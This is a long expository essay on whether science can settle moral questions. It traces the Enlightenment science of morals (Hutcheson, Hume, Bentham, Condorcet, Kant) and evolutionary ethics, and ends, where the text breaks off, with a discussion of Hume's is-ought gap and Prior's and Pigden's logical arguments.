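# Can Science Settle Moral Questions? From the Enlightenment Science of Morals to Evolutionary Ethics

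## What it would mean for science to settle a moral question

The science of morals is the attempt to answer questions of right and wrong with the methods of natural science. It took shape in the eighteenth century, when philosophers in Britain and France hoped to explain human conduct as Isaac Newton had explained the motion of the planets. After Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* (1859) and *The Descent of Man* (1871), people with similar hopes turned to biology. Evolutionary ethics is any use of evolutionary theory to explain, justify, revise or discredit morality. Its best-known modern statement is *Consilience* (1998), in which the American biologist Edward O. Wilson expected ethics to join the natural sciences in one connected body of explanation. Critics in every period have objected that nobody can work out how to act solely from knowledge of how the world is.

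The two sides often talk past each other, because "moral question", "science" and "settle" can each mean several things.

### Claims, principles and methods

A descriptive claim is about how things are, were or will be, such as "the Romans kept slaves". A normative claim is about what people ought to do, or about what is good or bad, such as "the Romans ought not to have kept slaves". A claim about moral opinion can still be descriptive. For example, a historian can check the claim "most Romans thought slavery permissible" against what Romans wrote.

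People usually defend one moral claim by citing another, together with some facts. A nurse who thinks it would be wrong to give a certain child penicillin will mention the child's allergy and the principle that one should not endanger patients. If someone asks why one should not endanger patients, the nurse may cite a wider principle, such as that it is wrong to cause needless suffering. A fundamental moral principle is one that nobody derives from another moral principle together with facts. "Fundamental" does not mean important or certain, and people disagree about which principles are fundamental. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, has only one. Others have several and have to say what happens when they conflict.

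Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know them. Whether eating meat is wrong is a normative question, but whether there is any fact of the matter is a metaethical one.

Philosophers have mostly given up looking for a single method that all the sciences share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method* nonetheless lists activities commonly taken as marks of science, among them systematic observation, experiment, and the making and testing of hypotheses. The National Academy of Sciences' *Teaching About Evolution and the Nature of Science* (1998) restricts scientific explanations to those based on data that other scientists can confirm. A workable standard, then, is that a method is scientific if it relies on observation, experiment or measurement and produces explanations that other people can test. Economics, psychology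 and anthropology meet this standard as easily as chemistry does. The standard cannot be much looser, because if "science" covered all careful reasoning from evidence, a good deal of moral philosophy would already be science and the dispute would be settled by definition.

The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1983 that "moral experience" can test a moral principle in the same way: if we act against a theory's recommendation and judge that we did right, we have evidence against the theory. In *On the Relationship Between Science and Ethics* (2003), the biologist and philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replies that such a person has merely ignored a command, and that nobody can ignore the theory of gravity like that. This doesn't fully answer Held, because her evidence is the judgment that follows the act, and philosophers do revise theories that clash with firm judgments about cases. But the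 judgment "we did right" is itself a normative claim, so Held's procedure checks one normative claim against another. This is reasonable, but it differs from checking a hypothesis against an instrument.

Science could settle a moral question in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, scientific findings end a disagreement between people who already share the relevant principles. In the strong sense, the findings determine the answer without any added moral premise. Most of the controversy is about the strong sense, though writers on both sides sometimes argue as if evidence for the weak one were enough.

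### Two senses of "morality"

The word "morality" is ambiguous in a similar way. *Morality* (Barrett, 2026), an entry for an encyclopedia of cognitive science, distinguishes a descriptive use, for what people judge to be good or bad and how those judgments affect their lives, from a normative use, for what actually is good or bad. Cognitive scientists have mostly studied morality in the descriptive sense. In one common design, they give volunteers short stories that vary separately whether a character intends harm and whether harm follows, so they can tell how much weight people give to intentions and how much to results. Barrett, an anthropologist who has studied this in small-scale societies, reports that the balance appears to differ with context and between people, and that some scholars regard it as a major dimension of cultural difference.

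If further studies covered every society, anthropologists would know which ones excuse accidents. A village council would still have to decide whether to punish a man who poisoned a well by mistake, even if it knew how every other council would vote.

In the normative sense, "morality" means how people ought to live, whatever any society thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* defines it more formally as a code of conduct that, under specified conditions, all rational people would put forward. Philosophers disagree about what those conditions are, and much of moral theory consists of this argument. Societies may never have followed such a code. The claim that "morality evolved" is therefore easy to defend if it means that humans acquired the capacity to make moral judgments over many generations, but much harder to make sense of if "morality" means how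 people ought to live.

### Kitcher's four jobs for biology

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher drew the most useful map of the territory in "Four Ways of 'Biologicizing' Ethics" (1993), an essay critical of Wilson's claims for biology. Kitcher separated four jobs that a biologist might offer to do for ethics:

1. Explain how people came to have moral concepts and to make moral judgments.
2. Supply facts that, when people join them to moral principles they already hold, yield conclusions they had not yet drawn.
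3. Decide whether ethics is objective, that is, whether any moral claims are true whatever people feel or think about them.
4. Supply new fundamental moral principles.

Most philosophers accept that biologists can explain people's moral feelings and supply facts relevant to ethics, though they argue over how much either will achieve. They disagree about whether biology can determine if ethics is objective or supply its fundamental principles. The main reason to distinguish these tasks is that success at one is no evidence of success at another. A biologist might, for example, explain every moral feeling people have without justifying any of them.

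All four jobs draw on Darwin's theory of natural selection. Individuals in a population differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others, so the traits of the more successful variants spread. *Fluctuating selection* describes a measured case on Daphne Major, an island in the Galápagos. A drought in 1976–77 favoured plants with large, tough seeds, which only finches with unusually large, powerful beaks could eat, and beak depth in the population had increased by 1978. After heavy rain in 1983, plants with small, soft seeds became more common again, and within a few years beaks had roughly returned to their earlier size. The finches did not plan these changes, and a larger or smaller beak was better only for getting food in a particular year.

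Biologists extend the theory to behaviour. Close relatives share many genes, so a disposition to help kin can spread even if it leaves the helper with fewer offspring. A disposition to help unrelated neighbours can spread if they tend to help in return. It is less clear how much of moral judgment this explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* treats it as uncontroversial that the general capacity for moral judgment has some sort of evolutionary explanation, but leaves open whether selection favoured that capacity directly or it is a by-product of general intelligence. Explaining the capacity also does not necessarily explain particular moral beliefs, just as an account of how brains evolved does not explain why people believe particular theorems.

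### A village and its forest

An example adapted from Kitcher shows how the jobs differ. A poor village stands beside a forest. If the villagers clear the forest and plant crops, they can feed their children better and pay for a school. Should they clear it?

A biologist might ask why the villagers feel so strongly that their own children come first. Selection for care of offspring is plausibly part of the answer, and local custom is another. The biologist might also ask why some people elsewhere in the country are distressed at the thought of the trees coming down. Good answers to both questions would help a mediator, but they would not settle which of the two feelings, if either, the villagers ought to act on.

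Science helps the villagers more when it supplies facts. They argue that parents ought to feed and school their children as well as they can, that clearing the forest will let them do so, and that they therefore ought to clear it unless something weightier counts against it. The second claim is descriptive and may be false.

*Cropland expansion links climate extremes and diets in Nigeria* (Khan, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examined something close to it. Southern Nigeria lost 42 percent of its forest between 1998 and 2021, and most of the cleared land became cropland within five years. The study used surveys of 814 rural clusters, each of about 15 households, that recorded how many of ten food groups young children had eaten the previous day. The average was about 3.5, below the usual minimum of five for an adequate diet. Children ate more varied food where there had been more forest ten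 years earlier, and this association was about as strong as the one with household wealth. Cropland expansion had no significant association with their diets.

These are correlations, and although the researchers controlled for wealth, education, distance to roads and many other factors, villages near forests may differ in ways nobody recorded. Dietary variety is also only a proxy for good nutrition, and the study did not examine whether farm income paid for schooling. The study gives the villagers reason to doubt their second step but does not refute it for their own land. If they reject that step, their conclusion loses its support, even though their moral principles have not changed.

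Economists can also find out whether the villagers have other options. J-PAL's *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services to Enhance Conservation* describes a randomized trial of a scheme that paid people to leave their trees standing, covering 1,099 landowners in 121 Ugandan villages. Tree cover fell by about 4 percent in the villages with the scheme and by about 9 percent in the others. Because the villages were assigned at random, the difference is good evidence that the payments worked. A village with such an offer may not have to choose between its forest and its school.

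Other villages will have to choose between conservation and income. *Socio-economic and environmental trade-offs in Amazonian protected areas and Indigenous territories* (den Braber, Oldekop and colleagues, 2024) compared protected and similar unprotected parts of the Brazilian Amazon between 2000 and 2010. In strictly protected areas, deforestation was 54 percent lower than in the matched areas, and household income grew more. In Indigenous territories, deforestation was 69 percent lower, but income grew about 25 percent less. The paper calls for further measures so that conservation does not leave Indigenous communities worse off. That conclusion is normative, so it needs a premise about fairness as well as the figures. The premise is easy to miss because few readers would reject it.

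After ecologists and economists have done all this work, several questions remain, including whose interests count. The villagers' children's interests presumably do, but so may those of farmers downstream who depend on the forest for water, people abroad whom a warmer climate will harm, and the animals that live in the forest. A zoologist can study whether a monkey suffers when it loses its habitat, but whether its suffering should weigh against a child's schooling is a normative question.

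Another is how to compare people alive now with people not yet born. Economists often count a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years as worth *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r* is a yearly discount rate. At 3 percent, a benefit a century away counts for about a nineteenth of the same benefit now. At 1 percent it counts for more than a third, so the choice of rate can decide whether the forest stands. Part of that choice is factual. Money will matter less to future people if they are richer, and economists can try to forecast whether they will be. They can also measure how people trade present money for future money in markets. But the claim that the villagers ought to weigh their great-grandchildren's welfare by the market's rate is normative, and economists disagree about it.

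The villagers and their critics might agree on every fact and still disagree about the forest. A biologist could argue that ethics is not objective, because evolution gave both sides their feelings and no moral facts are needed to explain those feelings, so there is nothing for either side to be mistaken about. Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone feels or thinks about them, reject the claim that moral facts are not needed. Some of them say that people came to believe in equal human dignity partly because they grasped that human beings have it, so an explanation that left out this moral fact would be incomplete. Those who follow the sociologist Émile Durkheim in thinking that what is moral is whatever a community agrees on could settle the matter with a well-run survey of the village. So whether the descriptive study of morality can answer normative questions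 depends in part on a metaethical view that the study itself does not establish.

The most ambitious role for science would be to supply a new fundamental moral principle. Suppose a biologist discovers that humans evolved a deep attachment to wooded landscapes and concludes that the villagers ought to keep the forest. A colleague could point out that humans also evolved to put their own children first, and conclude with as much justification that the villagers ought to cut it down. To choose between the two attachments, the villagers need a principle for deciding which evolved dispositions to encourage, and neither discovery provides one. Evolved dispositions can also be harmful. Male lions that take over a pride tend to kill cubs that are not their own, and if men had evolved a similar tendency towards stepchildren, that would be no reason to act on it.

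Klenk, in *Evolutionary Ethics*, calls the prospects for deriving normative principles from evolutionary theory "dim". A science of ethics need not rest on evolutionary biology, however. Ethical naturalists hold that moral facts, if there are any, are natural facts that empirical inquiry can study, and many of them are as wary as Klenk of deriving morals from evolutionary history. They still need to explain how a finding about a forest, for example, could be or support a conclusion about what to do with it. David Hume had noticed by 1740 that writers on morals tended to pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. He made this observation in a book whose subtitle described it as an attempt to introduce the experimental method into moral subjects.

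## The Enlightenment plan for a science of morals, 1725 to 1795

That book was Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and its readers were already familiar with the ambition in its subtitle. Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) had shown that one law of attraction accounts for falling stones, the tides and the paths of the planets. Moralists took two lessons from it. The first was that a few principles might explain a vast range of apparently unrelated facts. The second was that they might establish such principles without knowing the inner nature of the things involved, which mattered because nobody knew what a mind was. Newton had given the law of gravity and declined to guess at its cause.

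Newton himself had encouraged the hope, suggesting in the later editions of the *Opticks* that once natural philosophy was perfected, moral philosophy would advance too. He thought that by studying nature people would learn about God, who made them, and what they owed him. The writers who took up the plan mostly looked for evidence in human beings instead.

### Hutcheson's algebra

Francis Hutcheson, an Irish-born philosopher who later taught at Glasgow, took the model most literally. On the title page of the first edition of *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), he promised an attempt at "a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality". Thomas Hobbes and Bernard Mandeville had traced morality to self-interest. Hutcheson replied that people have a moral sense, which makes them approve of a kind action, even one that brings them nothing, as involuntarily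 as a good ear takes pleasure in harmony. He held that this sense approves of benevolence, the desire for other people's happiness.

The algebra is a way of estimating benevolence, which nobody can see directly. Let *M* be the "moment of good", the quantity of public good that a person produces. Let *B* be the person's benevolence and *A* their ability. Hutcheson's axiom is

*M* = *B* × *A*, and therefore *B* = *M*/*A*.

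Suppose, using invented figures, that a merchant does 50 of the 500 units of good he could do, while a labourer does all 4 of the 4 he could do. The merchant has done more than twelve times as much good, but his benevolence is 0.1 and the labourer's is 1. No one can score above 1, because no one can do more good than they are able to. Hutcheson thought this was the truth in the Stoics' boast that an innocent person who does their utmost can equal the gods in virtue.

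Hutcheson treated self-interest as "another Force" acting on the agent. He wrote *S* for self-love and *I* = *S* × *A* for the private good it produces. When a good deed also benefits the agent, self-love adds to benevolence, so *M* = (*B* + *S*) × *A* and *B* = (*M* − *I*)/*A*. When the deed brings the agent loss or danger, self-love works against benevolence, and *B* = (*M* + *I*)/*A*. If the merchant gave his 50 units partly to win custom worth 30, his benevolence falls to 0.04. If he gave them in spite of an equal loss, it rises to 0.16. Advantages he did not intend and losses he did not foresee make no difference. Hutcheson treated evil the same way, with hatred in place of benevolence, though he thought most harm came from self-love and carelessness.

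This contained a good argument against the view that approval is an estimate of personal advantage. If people approved only of what profited them, they would care about *M* and ignore *A*. Nobody likes a barren farm any better on hearing that it yields as much as it can, yet people admire a small kindness far more on hearing that it was all a poor friend could do. Hobbes's followers had to answer this observation about how people judge.

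Hutcheson's rule for choosing between actions is better known than his algebra. The virtue of an action is in "compound Ratio" of the degree of happiness it brings and the number of people who enjoy it, so the best action "procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* takes "compound Ratio" to suggest that average happiness is what counts. That seems wrong, because Hutcheson uses the same phrase for the product *M* = *B* × *A*, and multiplying degree by number gives total happiness. The encyclopedia is right that he was not a utilitarian of the later kind. He gives no moral credit for good results the agent did not intend, and he ranks actions as more or less virtuous without saying how much duty requires.

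Hutcheson added the equations for self-interest in the second edition (1726), but dropped the promise of mathematics from its title page. He removed the formulas in the fourth edition (1738), explaining in the preface that they "appear'd useless, and were disagreeable to some Readers". The sheets were already printed when his corrections arrived, and the printers had to replace some, so a few copies still contain the equations. He kept the same axioms in words: virtue varies directly with the good done and inversely with ability.

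He was right that the symbols added little. An astronomer can measure two masses and the distance between them, calculate the force, and check whether the bodies move accordingly. Nobody can measure benevolence except by dividing *M* by *A*, so no observation could show that *M* = *B* × *A* is false, which makes the equation closer to a definition of *B* than to a law.

Hutcheson described people's approval of benevolence, including benevolence from which they gain nothing. He assumed that what the moral sense approves of is good, and that happiness is what a good person should want for others. John Balguy, an English clergyman, attacked the first assumption in 1728. He argued that if virtue depends on instincts that God could have made different, or even opposite, then virtue is arbitrary. Hutcheson could answer that a benevolent God would never have given people a taste for cruelty. But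 this helps only if benevolence is good for some reason besides our moral sense's approval of it. If a cruel God had made creatures who admire cruelty, they would have praised him just as sincerely. Liberty Fund's *Hutcheson and the Passions* also discusses Gilbert Burnet, another early critic, who asked how anyone could know without using reason that the moral sense was not misleading them.

### Hume's experiments

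Hume named Hutcheson among the English-language philosophers who had begun to put "the science of man" on a new footing. He thought the timing was unsurprising, because the study of human beings had also followed the study of nature by a century or more in ancient Greece. About as much time separated Thales from Socrates as separated Francis Bacon from these recent writers. "Moral subjects" in Hume's subtitle means human thought, feeling and conduct in general, not only right and wrong.

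Hume used "experiment" to mean the observation of ordinary life, not a laboratory trial. He pointed out that someone who wants to know how one body affects another can put them together and watch, but someone who puts himself in a situation to find out how he would feel in it disturbs the feeling by watching it. The moral philosopher must therefore "glean up" experiments by observing how people behave in company, in business and in their pleasures, and then compare the cases. Hume would not go beyond experience to any supposed ultimate nature of the mind, and he wanted as few causes as would explain the facts. When he argues about morals, he relies on two maxims close to the first two rules of reasoning in Newton's *Principia*, that we should not add causes once one is sufficient and that we should assign the same cause to similar effects.

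Hume wanted to explain why people approve of characters who do nothing for them. His explanation is sympathy, the passing of a feeling from one person to another, as motion passes between strings wound to the same tightness. A spectator sees the signs of a feeling in someone's face or voice, infers the feeling, and forms so lively an idea of it that the idea becomes the feeling. Sympathy can also start from the causes of a feeling. Hume says that seeing bandages laid out and irons heated for an operation would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun.

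To show that sympathy produces moral approval, Hume looks for a case that nothing else can explain, and he chooses justice. A single just act may do harm, as when a judge takes money from a poor man and gives it to the rich man who owns it. The benefit to society comes only from the whole system of property and law. Yet people approve warmly of justice even when neither their own interests nor their friends' are involved. Hume infers that the good of society must please them, and that the good of strangers can do so only through sympathy. Sympathy is therefore enough to produce approval in this case. Generosity, clemency and charity also benefit society, and by the maxim of few causes Hume explains approval of them in the same way. He then extends the explanation to traits that are useful only to their owner. A stranger's skill in business does nothing for Hume, yet he esteems the man for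 it. He ends with four sources of approval, since a trait may be useful or agreeable, either to its possessor or to others.

Hume raised an objection to his own account. Sympathy weakens with distance but esteem does not. People feel more for a neighbour than for someone in China, yet they call the same qualities virtues in both. He replied that people correct for distance in morals as they do in vision. A face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close by, but nobody thinks it has become less beautiful. People judge character from a "common point of view", that of the person judged and those who deal with him, because otherwise they could never agree or even converse on reasonable terms. A man may love his diligent servant more than he loves the Roman patriot Marcus Brutus without ranking the servant higher. Hume admitted that feelings often do not follow the corrected judgment.

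Hume's account is much nearer to science than Hutcheson's algebra. It has a mechanism, a case chosen to isolate that mechanism, and an answer to contrary evidence. Its weak step is the extension from justice to the other virtues. Sympathy could explain why people admire generosity, but Hume did not show that it does. People may admire generosity for several reasons at once, and he had no way of varying them separately.

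Most of the theory is description. Hume had noticed how easily writers slide from "is" to "ought", and he was usually careful to say which qualities people *call* virtuous. But he was less careful when he called the pleasures seen from the common point of view the "standard of virtue and morality", and when he said that the general opinion of mankind is "perfectly infallible" on moral questions. His normative premise is that we should go by people's feelings once they are corrected for distance and partiality.

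In his account of chastity, Hume argues that men will work to support children only if they believe the children are theirs. Because a man, unlike a woman, can be mistaken about which children are his, society attaches a special shame to infidelity in women. Habit then extends the rule to women past child-bearing, to whom the original reason does not apply. This is quite a plausible explanation of the double standard, but Hume also treats the standard as justified by the public interest. A reader who thinks it unfair can accept all of his observations and still deny that the convenience of fathers is a good enough reason for it.

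The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* points out that Hume also resisted Hutcheson's attempt to reduce all morality to benevolence, because he thought people's generosity was too limited to explain respect for property. He did not share the taste for moral arithmetic either. He thought princes may break their word more readily than private persons, but said that no one could "reduce to numbers" how much more readily.

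### Bentham's account book

Jeremy Bentham, an English legal reformer, thought legislators lacked the numbers they needed. He begins *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed in 1780, published in 1789) by placing mankind under two "sovereign masters", pain and pleasure, which both cause what people do and show them what they ought to do. Under his principle of utility, people should approve or disapprove of every action according to its tendency to increase or diminish the happiness of those concerned. He argues that because a community is a "fictitious body", its interest is the sum of its members' interests. Bentham wanted to calculate whether an act or a law would do more good than harm, whereas Hutcheson had calculated how good a person was.

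The fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* lists seven circumstances that fix the value of a pleasure or pain:

- intensity
- duration
- certainty
- propinquity, or how soon it will come
- fecundity, the chance that more of the same kind will follow
- purity, the chance that the opposite kind will not follow
- extent, the number of people affected

The legislator takes one person, adds up the pleasures and pains that the act causes immediately and later, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. The legislator then does the same for everyone else affected and adds the results.

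Bentham gave no figures, so this example uses invented ones. A town council must decide whether to allow an evening street market that would please four traders and annoy six neighbours. The council scores the intensity of each person's pleasure or annoyance from 1 to 5, then multiplies it by its duration in hours and its probability. Propinquity, or nearness in time, doesn't affect the comparison because everything happens in the same week.

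| | One trader | One neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| First pleasure | 4 × 5 hours = +20 | 0 |
| First pain | 0 | noise, 3 × 5 hours = −15 |
| Later pleasure (fecundity) | 50% chance of a treat worth 10 = +5 | 0 |
| Later pain (impurity) | tiredness, 1 × 3 hours = −3 | 0 |
| Balance | +22 | −15 |
| Multiplied by extent | × 4 = +88 | × 6 = −90 |

The total is −2, so the council should refuse. If it had scored the noise at 2 instead of 3, the neighbours' total would be −60, the grand total +28, and the council should agree. The decision therefore depends on an intensity that nobody has measured. The sum also puts a trader's 4 and a neighbour's 3 on the same scale, though the council has no way to compare them.

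Bentham came close to conceding this. He argued that his method was nothing new, since people already value a landed estate by how long they will hold it, how certain they are to get it, and how soon. But he said they never consider the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it. The price of land therefore reflects the circumstances that can be counted but not intensity, which decides the example above. Bentham did not expect anyone to work through the whole process before every judgment or law, but he thought people should keep it in view, and that the closer they came to it, the more exact their reasoning would be.

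The list is useful even without numbers, because a legislator who goes through it is less likely to forget the neighbours. But the sum rests on normative premises that do not come from measurement: that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, that everyone's pleasure counts, and that the total matters however it is shared. Even if pleasure and pain govern everyone's conduct, it would not follow that a person moved by their own pleasure ought to promote the community's.

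Bentham knew that he had not proved the principle of utility, and wrote that what people use to prove everything else "cannot itself be proved". Instead, he challenged his opponents to name another principle. If a man makes his own feelings the standard for everybody, Bentham calls that despotic. If each person's feelings are a standard only for that person, there are as many standards as people and no argument is possible. This works well against critics who have only their feelings to offer, but not against one with a different general principle, such as Kant, who had published his four years before Bentham's book appeared.

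### Condorcet's votes and laws of progress

In the same year as that critic, 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a long essay on the probability of majority decisions. Its best-known result, the jury theorem, concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose three voters are each right with probability 0.6 and decide independently. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

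0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

So the three together do better than any one of them. Larger groups do better still. Suppose two voters join a group with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote. They correct a wrong majority if both are right, and overturn a right one if both are wrong. Let *p* be each voter's chance of being right and *q* = 1 − *p* the chance of being wrong. The net gain in the group's chance of being right is a positive number multiplied by *p* − *q*, so it is positive whenever *p* is above one half. Eleven voters at 0.6 are right about 75 percent of the time, and 101 voters about 98 percent. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, adding voters makes the group less likely to be right, and three voters are right with probability 0.352. If two of the three copy the third, the group does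 no better than one voter.

The theorem is real mathematics, and one can check each of its conditions, at least in principle, for a question such as whether the accused set fire to the barn. Applying it to whether arson deserves death requires the further assumption that this question also has a correct answer and that voters are more likely than not to find it. The theorem cannot establish that assumption, but Condorcet accepted it readily because he believed in natural rights.

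Condorcet made a larger claim in *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795), which he wrote in hiding from the revolutionary government not long before his death in 1794. Near the end of the book, he notes that natural scientists trust general laws to be constant whether or not anyone knows them, and he sees no reason why this should be less true of the development of people's intellectual and moral capacities. He concludes that a philosopher may forecast the human future from the past, provided he claims no more certainty than his observations support. Condorcet forecast the end of inequality between nations, growing equality within them, and the improvement of humankind itself.

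Condorcet's *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, published in English translation in 1796, argues that most wrongdoing comes from people's mistakes about their own interest or from bad laws and institutions. As knowledge spreads and laws improve, people will behave better, because nature has joined truth, happiness and virtue inseparably. Condorcet also expected calculation to help improve society. The mathematics of life expectancy could support funds that pay pensions to the old and to widows out of the contributions of those who die early, and where two policies have nearly equal advantages, only calculation can show which is better. Hume had explained the unequal rights of the sexes by their usefulness in the case of chastity, but Condorcet found no origin for them except the abuse of strength.

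Condorcet's forecast does not follow from the constancy of natural laws. Constant laws also produce tides, which go out as well as in, so he needed separate evidence that moral change runs in one direction. He offered the history of knowledge, which is fair evidence of progress in science but weaker evidence of progress in conduct. He also assumed a moral standard when he called the predicted changes "betterment", since a loyal monarchist could have accepted every one of his predictions and considered the result a decline.

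### Kant's objection

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) rejects the whole plan of basing ethics on human nature. Kant starts from what he takes to be the ordinary idea of duty. On this idea, a moral law must hold without exception, whatever anyone happens to want, and must bind every rational being, not only humans. Observation can show what humans are like, what they approve of and what usually makes them happy, but all of this could have been different. Kant concludes that what we learn by observation may yield useful advice but cannot be the basis of a moral law.

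Kant applied this to happiness. He agreed that everyone wants to be happy, but argued that an instruction to promote happiness binds only those who want the result, and that nobody knows exactly what will make them happy. Riches may bring envy and worry, and a long life may be a long misery. He put Hutcheson's moral sense in the same class, arguing that feelings differ in degree from one person to another and cannot give a uniform measure of good and evil. Kant instead based morality on the rule that people should act only on a principle they could will everyone to follow. He thought reason could apply this test without any facts about human feelings.

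Kant admired Newton's physics. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he recommended that moralists imitate chemists by separating the empirical parts of people's moral judgments from the rational parts. He also accepted that anyone who applies moral laws to human beings needs to know a good deal about human beings.

The full objection depends on the premise that morality binds all rational beings. Hume would have denied this, since he thought creatures without human feelings would have no virtue or vice. Kant's main evidence for the premise is that ordinary people think of duty in this way, which is itself an observation about people. In the last part of the *Groundwork* he tried to show that the moral law really does bind us, and philosophers still dispute whether he succeeded. Even if the premise is false, a smaller objection remains. Balguy had asked Hutcheson why anyone should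 obey an instinct merely because they have it, and describing the instinct more accurately or adding up its effects more carefully does not answer him.

### Before natural selection

None of these writers had a theory of natural selection. They saw human nature as something that God had designed, that history had improved, or that one simply had to accept. Hutcheson noticed that people admire kindness to strangers more than equal kindness to one's own children. In his third edition, he argued that the "Author of Nature" made wider goodwill lovelier to us because it does more good. Hume held that some admired qualities please people through original principles of human nature "which cannot be accounted for".

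Condorcet came nearest to a biological account. He knew that breeders change domestic animals, and he thought that parents probably pass on strength, intelligence and moral sensibility, perhaps including improvements gained through education. His theory had inheritance but no selection, and he died in 1794, 65 years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The people who added evolutionary biology to the plan after 1859, including E. O. Wilson, who admired Condorcet, saw themselves as the Enlightenment's heirs.

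## Hume's gap between is and ought, and later attempts to cross it

Hume made the observation in the last paragraph of a section of the *Treatise* entitled *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. He says that every moral writer he has read starts by proving that God exists or making remarks about human affairs, and then suddenly connects every sentence with "ought" instead of "is". "Ought" expresses a new relation, so he thinks writers should explain how they can deduce it from relations that are "entirely different from it". He believes that readers who watched for this step would see through "all the vulgar systems of morality". Philosophers now use the terms "is–ought gap" and "Hume's Law" for the principle that a conclusion about what ought to be does not follow from premises only about what is.

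### Reason and the discovery of vice

Hume wrote the section against moral rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, who thought that people discover right and wrong by reason alone, as they discover the truths of geometry. His best-known argument starts from the premise that moral opinions influence what people do, since people often act because they think something is their duty and hold back because they think it unjust. Reason alone, Hume says, has no such influence. It can show a man that a fruit exists and how to reach it, but he will not move unless he wants the fruit. Hume concludes that moral opinions cannot come from reason alone.

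The argument works only if moral opinions move people to act without any further desire, a claim Hume does not defend, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A woman who returns a lost purse because she thinks she ought to may also want to do what she ought, and that desire may be part of what moves her.

Hume also argued by elimination. He thought that reason only compares ideas and infers matters of fact. If vice were a relation found by comparing ideas, it would be present wherever that relation is. A sapling that grows up and kills the oak that seeded it stands to the oak as a murderous child stands to a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. One objection is that a tree has no will. Hume replied that the will only causes the killing and does not change the relation between killer and killed. This reply is a little hasty, because a rationalist could say that *knowingly*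 killing one's parent is itself a relation, one that no tree can have. Hume also denied that vice is a matter of fact in the action. He thought that anyone who examines a wilful murder will find passions, motives and thoughts, but will find the vice only by turning to their own disapproval.

A critic who adds the victim's death to Hume's inventory must still explain why the death makes the act vicious. Hume raised the same difficulty against William Wollaston, an English writer who held that every wrong act is a kind of false statement. On this theory, Hume says in a footnote, an affair with his neighbour's wife would be wrong because someone looking through the window might take her for his own wife, so he could make himself innocent by shutting the window. Even if every wrong act were a kind of lie, Wollaston would still have to explain why lying is wrong.

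### Logic, motivation or a request for an explanation

Philosophers have read the closing paragraph in three ways. Charles Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, takes it as a point about logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. Logicians of Hume's day taught that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was not already in its premises, and Pigden thinks Hume relied on this rule. To get from "God commands me to do this" to "I ought to do this", one must add the premise "if God commands something, I ought to do it", which already contains an "ought".

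Other philosophers, among them R. M. Hare in the twentieth century, connected Hume's paragraph with motivation. They thought that moral judgments guide action because they are more like commands or expressions of feeling than statements, a view now called non-cognitivism. If this is right, no factual statement can entail a moral judgment, because moral judgments cannot be true or false. But one can accept the gap without accepting non-cognitivism. Ralph Cudworth, a rationalist, had already made much the same point as Hume in the seventeenth century, and Thomas Reid, who believed that moral judgments are true or false, readily accepted Hume's observation.

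Still others think Hume was asking for an explanation that he believed he could provide. He often draws moral conclusions from facts about how people feel. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he defines virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and anyone who accepts the definition can learn what is virtuous by finding out what spectators approve of. Qu's *Prescription, Description, and Hume's Experimental Method* proposes another route, in which Hume collects people's moral judgments, looks for general principles behind them, and then uses the principles to correct the judgments that do not fit. This method produces moral advice, which many critics have said a descriptive method cannot do, but only because its data include moral judgments.

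The logical reading and the request for an explanation fit together, since a writer who cannot deduce "ought" from "is" needs to explain the step some other way. The claim about motivation is separate, and a person could reject it and still accept the gap.

### Prior's tea-drinkers

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended the logical claim in a book of 1949 and then, in *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960), argued that it was false. One of his examples runs as follows:

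- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, tea-drinking is common in England or else every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The argument is silly but valid, because any statement *A* entails "*A* or *B*", whatever *B* is. If the conclusion is a moral claim, Prior has derived an "ought" from an "is". A defender of Hume will want to say that it is not really a moral claim. In that case it may serve as a non-moral premise in another valid argument:

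- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Tea-drinking is common in England or else every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This conclusion is plainly moral. So wherever we put the mixed sentence, a moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises.

In 1961 J. M. Shorter replied that such arguments are useless to anyone trying to decide what to do. He was right, but a defender of Hume needs a reason to think that no useful example will ever be found. Alasdair MacIntyre later raised this problem for attempts to save the thesis by narrowing it. Unless the narrower version follows from some general principle of logic, he argued, the only evidence for it is that nobody has found a counterexample yet.

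Pigden set out to supply the general principle. He noticed that one can replace the moral part of Prior's conclusion with any claim. If tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Pigden calls a word vacuous in a conclusion if swapping it throughout for any other word of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. He then proves that if a non-logical word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, it is vacuous.

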